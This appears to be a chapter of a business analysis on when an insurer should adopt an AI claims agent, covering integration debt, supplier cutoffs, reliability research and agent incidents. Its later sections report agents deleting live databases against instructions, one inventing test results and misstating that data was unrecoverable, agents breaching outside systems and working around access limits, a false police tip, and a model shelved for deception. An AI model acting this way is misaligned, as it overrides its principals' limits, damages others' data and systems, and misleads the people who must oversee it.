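Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, applies the idea to systems that learn from data. It estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that connects that code to everything else. It also warns that "changing anything changes everything", because a learned system mixes its inputs and no part of it stays independent of the others.

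Agents have the same problem with their prompts. If an insurer adds a sentence to a prompt to fix how its agent handles water damage claims, it may also change how the agent handles fire claims. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) searched about 93,000 Python files that use language models, looking for comments in which programmers admit to leaving work unfinished. Prompts were the largest source of debt specific to language models. This method finds only debt that a programmer noticed and wrote down, so the true amount is presumably larger.

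Some of this code exists only because a model was weak. Engineers call it scaffolding, and it splits a task into small steps, repeats the goal to the model or retries failed actions. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave a model special commands for viewing and editing files because models of the time handled the ordinary ones badly. In 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code and uses only the standard command line. With newer models it solved about 65% of the problems in a well-known set of real software bugs, so most of the earlier scaffolding had become unnecessary in about a year.

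Outdated scaffolding can waste money and, worse, keep a company from benefiting from a better model. Suppose the insurer builds a component that summarizes long claim files because its model loses track of them. The next model can read the whole file, but it receives only the summaries, so it misses the same details as before. The system's upgrade capture, the share of later improvement that an installed system gets without a new integration project, is therefore low. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* lists design features that raise it, including a model that can be replaced separately, and data and testing tools that are kept outside the supplier's product.

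Controls such as payment limits and independent logs protect the insurer from any model, however good, and are worth building well. Code that makes up for a model's current weakness should be quick to write and easy to delete.

### Two interruptions in 2026

A supplier can also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's work. Anthropic's customers learned this twice in 2026.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,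 and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce".

The models had been out for three days when the order came, so few core systems can have depended on them. Older Claude models kept working throughout. The companies most exposed were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk Greenberg Traurig pointed out at the time in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm also advised companies to check their customer commitments, data rules and testing requirements before rerouting work to another model, so an insurer that starts those checks on the day of the cutoff has no fallback that day.

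Anthropic also added a stricter safety filter before Fable 5 came back. The filter stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes them to an older model, so customers who reconnected a coding agent on 1 July had reason to test it again.

If the insurer's agent had run on Fable 5 alone, about 10,400 claims would have had to be processed another way during those 19 days. At $15 a claim, the lost savings would be only $156,000. Staffing would be harder, because settling those claims over the 12 weekdays would take about 43 handlers at 20 claims a day each, and the insurer may have let them go.

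The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic developed more slowly and has lasted much longer. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the Pentagon also barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere.

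Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems proved difficult. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir, a major defence software supplier, would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to a person familiar with the matter. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that people have to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

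A federal court in California set aside a parallel designation in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the main one by two votes to one. More than six months after the removal order, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could still continue the removal. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case remained open in November.

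Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to any buyer of AI systems. Anthropic argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An insurer also needs the new versions, and with each one it accepts whatever the developer has changed.

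Companies that had no dispute with Anthropic also had to act. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned contractors that their government customers, or the larger contractors they work under, might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products. A firm can therefore lose access to its model because of a customer's dispute with the developer.

Two events at one company, both caused by one government, are too few to give a yearly probability, but an assumed one allows a rough estimate. If the insurer assumes a 10% chance each year of having to replace its supplier, and replacement costs $600,000, the expected cost is $60,000 a year, or 3% of what a good agent earns. If the insurer would have to repeat the whole $3 million integration, the expected cost is $300,000 a year, or 15%. Supplier risk is therefore a serious reason to wait only if switching would be expensive.

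### Open-weight models as a fallback

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. A company with a copy on its own machines can keep running it even if the developer retires the model.

The loss in quality from using an open-weight model is now small. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that tracks models over time, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on public sale. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

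The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, with a score that Fable 5 had reached in June. So by December, an American company could download a model that scored about as well as the one the Commerce Department had taken off the market six months earlier.

A delay of three to six months matters little for an agent meant to run five years. Open models may also suit claims work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use them for repetitive tasks such as back-office automation.

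An open-weight model is harder to run than to download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, before any is used to process claims. Most insurers would rent the model from a hosting company instead. They would then depend on a supplier again, but they could replace it, since several companies can host the same model. Some customers or regulators may also object to Kimi's custom licence or its Chinese developer.

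General benchmark scores are a poor guide to the costly errors a model might make on one insurer's claims. Keeping a copy of a second model as a fallback is worthwhile only if the insurer has already adapted its prompts to that model, tested it on past claims and obtained approval to use it. This preparation might cost $100,000 and take a few days' work each quarter.

### How much the insurer would need to recover

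All of this changes the earlier calculation only through the share of the $3 million that the insurer could recover if the agent proved bad. Recovery includes a refund, but it mostly means reusing work in place of something the insurer would otherwise have paid for.

Committing now was worth $0.79 million and waiting a year $1.52 million, a difference of $0.73 million. Now suppose that the insurer commits, finds after a year that the error rate is 0.75%, and recovers a share f of its spending. There is a 50% chance of that outcome, and the money arrives a year from now. At a discount rate of 10%, it adds

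0.5 × f × $3 million ÷ 1.1 = $1.364 million × f

to the value of committing now. Committing equals waiting when this closes the gap of $0.727 million:

f = 0.727 ÷ 1.364 = 53%.

The insurer should commit now if it can recover more than 53% of its spending, or $1.6 million. How much it can recover depends heavily on the agent's design. The next table compares an agent built inside one supplier's platform with one built so that the insurer can replace each part. All the figures are invented.

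| Spending | Cost | Recoverable, supplier's platform | Recoverable, replaceable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors and permissions | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Data preparation and written rules | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Process redesign and training | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Tests | $0.4 million | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
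| Set-up and prepaid fees | $0.4 million | $0 | $0.1 million |
| Total | $3.0 million | $0.5 million (17%) | $1.7 million (57%) |

Committing now is worth $1.02 million on the supplier's platform, clearly less than waiting, but $1.56 million with replaceable parts, slightly more than waiting.

Replaceable parts usually cost more to build. They add $0.55 million to the project's value, so an insurer that will commit now regardless should pay up to that much extra for them. But if the insurer can still wait, an extra cost of even $50,000 makes waiting the better choice again.

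The $1.7 million is also optimistic unless the insurer later connects another agent, so a board told that the work can be reused should ask what it would be used for. The connector, written rules and tests can serve another agent if the first failed because its model was poor, but most of that work has no second use if the insurer's claims are too irregular for any agent.

Staffing decisions can eliminate the advantage of connecting now. If the insurer dismisses handlers in the first year and later spends $0.5 million on replacing them, its net recovery falls from $1.7 million to $1.2 million, a recovery rate of 40%, and it should have waited. Keeping the handlers for that year preserves the option to back out, but their wages reduce the first year's savings.

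Several cheaper choices also help. The insurer can own its connector and build it to an open standard, keep its prompts and tests in its own files, and pay monthly instead of in advance. It can hold each payment for two days so it can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves.

A fast exit matters most if the agent is worse than expected. At an error rate of 1%, losses would exceed savings by $1 million a year. An insurer that needed six months to stop using the agent, as long as the Pentagon allowed itself, would lose $0.5 million during that time.

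### Waiting builds debt too

Managers who favour committing early can fairly argue that while an organisation waits, its old systems age, the people who understand them retire, and each new patch makes the eventual connection harder. The US Government Accountability Office has reported for years that federal agencies spend about 80% of their technology budgets on running and maintaining existing systems. The model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* assumes that waiting is free, which is unrealistic for an organisation that maintains a 30-year-old claims system.

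Staff don't wait either. In the *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Those tools were mostly chatbots, but a handler who now connects a personal agent to a work account creates an integration with no log, payment limit or owner. The insurer may discover it only when the handler leaves.

These costs can be large without reversing the insurer's decision. If a year's delay makes integration more expensive, the insurer pays the extra only when the agent proves good enough to connect. The integration cost would have to rise by $1.6 million, from $3 million to $4.6 million, before waiting lost its advantage. The insurer pays other costs, such as cleaning up after unofficial agents, whether or not the agent proves good enough, so those would have to reach only $0.8 million by the end of the year. A one-year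 delay rarely adds that much, but a delay of three or four years might.

Connecting an agent to an old system doesn't remove the need to replace it, either. If an insurer will replace its claims system in year five, a connector to the old system may be worthless in year six, and every process that comes to depend on that connector gives the insurer another reason to postpone the replacement.

An insurer can avoid part of the debt without committing to an agent. It can write down its handlers' unwritten rules, which is worth doing whichever agent it later connects, or if it connects none. It can also give staff an approved tool with read access, so that they have less reason to connect their own.

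## Estimating how much agents will improve during the delay

An insurer that waits a year will choose among next year's agents, so it needs an estimate of how many costly errors those agents will make. Few published trends measure these errors. Most track a model's average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or the length of the tasks it can finish. Both have risen very fast, but an agent can improve on either without becoming much safer to trust with payments.

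### Average success and reliability

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose settling a claim takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 98%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step cuts the share of claims with a mistake from 18% to 2%. To keep that share at 0.5%, the agent could make only one mistake in about 4,000 steps.

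The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent may notice that a search failed and repeat it, or it may misread the policy at step two and get everything afterwards wrong. The arithmetic is a guide to how quickly small errors accumulate, but a poor predictor of any particular agent's performance.

An average success rate also does not show whether an agent would give the same answer if it processed the same claim twice. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, it will succeed on all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Another agent with the same average could fail every time on one claim in ten and succeed every time on the rest. The second agent is far easier to manage, because the insurer can find out which claims it fails on and send those to a handler.

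Real agents fall somewhere in between, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two years of reliability measurements

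*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) measures reliability separately from average success. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Its twelve metrics measure four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

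Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was and had a language model check the record for broken rules.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and same cost on repeated runs | Little |
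| Robustness | Success despite tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already near the maximum on the first two, modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration noticeably better, discrimination better on τ-bench only |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Noticeably fewer violations |

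The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, since a higher success rate raises it only if the outcomes also become more uniform.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Safety was one of the clearest improvements, but the overall score excludes it because an average would hide rare disasters. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

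The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to an insurer. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of claims and reports 95% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which claims a handler should see. That requires discrimination, which means being less confident on the claims it gets wrong. The improvement on τ-bench is encouraging because customer service resembles claims work more than web research does. It is less encouraging that the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

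Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample, and the model that judged violations makes mistakes. The researchers used one agent design per benchmark and didn't test deliberate attacks such as planted text. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and an insurer buying in December 2026 would probably choose a newer model.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that estimates the model's chance of success at each task length. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the model itself usually needs much less time.

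METR (2026) gives the horizon at a success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons determine β, and the formula then gives a failure rate for a task of any length. The horizons below come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows the failure rate on a 24-minute task, which is about how long a handler spends on each claim when settling 20 in an eight-hour day.

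| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied failure rate at 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 12% |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled in three months, the 80% horizon rose by about two-fifths, and the implied failure rate on a short task barely changed. All of these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours at 50% success, and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

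Over longer periods the two horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. An insurer that needs its agent to be right more than 99% of the time therefore has to extrapolate from horizons at lower success rates.

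The curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 24-minute claim falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where task length is the poorest guide to difficulty.

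In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

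The update also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. METR still sees progress on this work, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

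A computer can check whether an agent subtracted the deductible from a claim correctly, so developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding right answers. It is much harder to train a model to decide whether a slow leak counts as sudden damage, because experienced claims handlers may disagree and a court may settle the matter two years later. An insurer should therefore expect arithmetic errors to disappear sooner than errors in judging coverage.

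### A test on real office work

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

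*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% in October. So within about a month, Anthropic's new version gained 17 points, while OpenAI's gained none. An insurer that expected "the next model" to be better could have been right or wrong, depending on its supplier.

A score of 65% doesn't mean the work is two-thirds automated. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. A claims agent could make a similar mistake by treating its own failed database search as proof that the customer has no policy.

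Agents did become good enough at one task, basic chart-making. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch is a small research organisation that doesn't handle insurance claims, so its scores don't transfer to an insurer. But an insurer may see a similar pattern, with agents able to handle, say, broken windscreen claims well before they can settle disputes about water damage.

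### Cheaper models, same integration

Using five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a hard science exam. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

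TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that this is the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. A customer that always moves to the newest model, or gives its agent longer tasks, may see its bill rise.

The insurer's bill for using the model is small anyway. If it pays 50 cents a claim, it spends $100,000 a year, and a 13-fold fall in price would save it $92,000 of that. Integration costs $3 million, of which only the $0.4 million for set-up and prepaid fees depends much on model prices. If that item also fell 13-fold, integration would still cost $2.63 million, but it would have to fall to $2.3 million to justify waiting a year on cost alone.

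Coding agents may make connectors and tests cheaper to build, which could bring the total closer to $2.3 million, but they do little to reduce the cost of redesigning the process and retraining staff.

Cheap models are more useful if the insurer spends the savings on checks. It could run the agent three times on every claim and take the majority answer. If each run had an independent 5% chance of giving the same wrong answer, that answer would win the majority only 0.7% of the time. In practice the runs aren't independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tend to fail together, so if one run misreads a clause, all three may misread it.

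### From a trend to a date

To use any of these trends, the insurer has to turn them into an error rate. It saves $3 million a year and loses $2,000 on each costly error among 200,000 claims, so its yearly gain in millions of dollars is 3 − 400e, where e is the error rate. Over five years at a 10% discount rate, $1 a year is worth $3.79 today. To recover the $3 million spent on integration, the insurer must therefore gain $0.79 million a year:

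3 − 400e = 0.79, so e = 0.55%.

The insurer needs to estimate when an agent will fall below that rate on its own claims. The target also gets stricter the longer the insurer waits, because fewer years remain to recover the money. The target is 0.51% for an agent connected after one year, 0.45% after two and 0.32% after three.

Now suppose the insurer knows that today's agent makes costly errors at a rate of 1%. An agent keeps the error rate it had when the insurer connected it, but each year's new agents have a lower one. The best time to connect an agent depends heavily on how much the rate falls each year.

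| Yearly fall in error rate | Rate after one year | Rate after two years | Best time to commit | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70% | 0.49% | Never | $0 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.25% | After two years | $1.63 million |
| 75% | 0.25% | 0.06% | After two years | $3.17 million |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.01% | After one year | $4.77 million |

Managers could describe the improvement in any of these rows as rapid. But if agents improve 30% a year, they won't meet the tightening target before the claims system is due for replacement, while at 50% a year the opportunity is worth $1.63 million.

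METR's curve is a rough guide to which row to use. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year and β stays at the value implied for Opus 4.6, the odds of failing a task of fixed length fall by about 75%. But the same curve implied almost no change on 24-minute tasks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the horizon data are compatible with very different rows of the table. They also include all failures, but many failed claims wouldn't be costly errors, because an agent that gives up and passes a claim to a handler loses only time.

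The insurer's own files are a better source. It can set aside 2,000 settled claims, hide the outcomes, run each new model on them, and have experienced handlers judge any disagreements with the original outcomes. It should find about 5 costly errors if the error rate is 0.25% and about 15 if it is 0.75%, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. It should run each claim several times, because a single run would miss inconsistency. After testing three or four models, it will have a trend in the rate of costly errors. Falling prices make the runs cheap, but they don't reduce the cost of the handlers' time.

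The calculation changes if an installed agent improves too. Suppose the error rate halves every year and an agent already in use gets the full benefit of each new model (complete upgrade capture). The best time to commit is then one year away instead of two, and the opportunity is worth $3.02 million instead of $1.63 million.

### Whether the next model will fix it

A supplier whose agent does badly in a test is likely to reply that the next model will fix the problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is never wrong is also consistent and can always be confident, but they note that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

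Progress also differs by field. GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch's general index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in maths. It trailed in software engineering, by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a November benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still weak at software engineering. If an insurer's claims processing had depended on a skill that stayed weak in this way, the insurer would have gained nothing by waiting, even though OpenAI's best model had improved.

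In the Princeton tests, several of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at telling which of their GAIA answers were right. Pan and colleagues warn that changing models may invalidate earlier evidence of reliability. An insurer that counts on the next model must therefore be prepared to reject it after retesting.

The next model may not arrive on time, either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

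Those are serious faults in an agent with access to payments, and they appeared in a newer version of a leading model. OpenAI caught them before release, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so the delay was short. Still, an insurer that had scheduled its integration around an October upgrade would have had staff and contractors waiting.

### If progress speeds up in 2027

Some forecasters would object that all these trends come from a slower period. AI now does much of the work of developing AI, which could keep shortening the time between new models. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

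Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human researchers, less than a year away. Davidson (2026) also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before in *Updates from METR report*, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

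Recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI improves. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. An insurer that rejects agents because today's are poor could also underestimate how quickly they will improve.

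The evidence for a doubling is incomplete. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measured part is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, and METR had no decisive evidence of its cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Reliability has also lagged behind benchmark scores. Faster research may close that gap if developers aim it at consistency, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

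Even if the forecasters are right, rapid progress can be a reason to wait. Suppose today's agent has an error rate of 0.25% and committing now is worth $4.58 million. If next year's agent halves that rate, waiting is worth $4.48 million, so the insurer should commit now. If progress is twice as fast and the rate falls to a quarter of today's, waiting is worth $5.20 million. Waiting has this advantage only if an agent installed now keeps its old error rate. If it receives every improvement, waiting a year brings the insurer no better agent and costs about $1.5 million.

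## Estimating which failures will come to light

For the insurer, waiting a year is worthwhile only if there is more than a 47% chance that the delay will reveal how often the agent makes costly errors. The insurer can learn part of this by running each new model on old claims. But some failures appear only when an agent works in a live system, and an insurer that waits will learn of them only if another firm suffers them, notices them and makes them public.

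### What tests on old claims miss

A test can miss rare situations. Suppose an exclusion clause applies to one claim in 500, and the agent misreads it every time. A random sample of 400 old claims has a 45% chance of containing no such claim. In a year of live use, with 200,000 claims, the agent would misread the clause about 400 times, costing the insurer $800,000.

Old systems also behave differently when they are busy. A 30-year-old claims system may record a payment but take too long to confirm it. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failure will pay the claim again. A test copy of the system answers at once because nobody else is using it, so the double payment never happens there.

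Old claim files contain no text aimed at an agent, because the claimants expected a person to read them. Once claimants learn that an agent settles claims, a few will include such text. The error rate can therefore rise after launch even if the model and the claims system stay the same.

An agent in a live system can often do more than its owner intended. The quickest way to connect one is to reuse an existing account, and old accounts accumulate permissions that nobody remembers granting. In a test, an unneeded permission to delete records does no harm because the records are only copies.

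Errors that nobody complains about are the hardest to find. A customer will probably call about being paid $300 too little, but probably not about being paid $300 too much. Overpayments can therefore continue until an auditor samples the files, and until then the agent's record shows fewer errors than it made.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing a Replit agent that wrote software for him and could change the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin posted about the loss on 18 July, the date that the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives for the incident.

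The agent's messages made the damage worse. According to the same database, the agent produced fake data, invented test results, and wrongly stated that the deletion could not be reversed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback feature that also restores the database. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got the data back.

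PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor, hit a login problem during a routine task and responded by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed this, but cautions that some details come from the agent's own account.

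Several human decisions made the loss possible. PocketOS had let the agent work on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The backups were stored in the same place as the data, and the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway then said it had recovered the data and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

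Both agents had instructions not to do what they did, so an insurer should not count a written rule as a control unless the claims system also enforces it. Both owners noticed the loss almost immediately, because a business can't run without its database, and both got their data back. After a wrong claim payment, however, the insurer's work continues as usual, so it may not notice the loss, and restoring a backup would not recover the money.

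### Failures found months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

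| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
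| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

Nobody stopped the agent as it read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. The damage was therefore small, but OpenAI discovered the breach only by reviewing billions of training and test runs.

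Reporting added another month. OpenAI sent its warning to a general address for tips from the public (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026), and the agency's staff first saw it in a daily check the next afternoon. OpenAI apologised for the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on their access. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and described most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

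On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching an investigator, which limited the damage. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

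More serious cases took longer to find. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but they were set up wrongly. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company also acknowledged that it had no warning of failures this severe from its pre-release checks.

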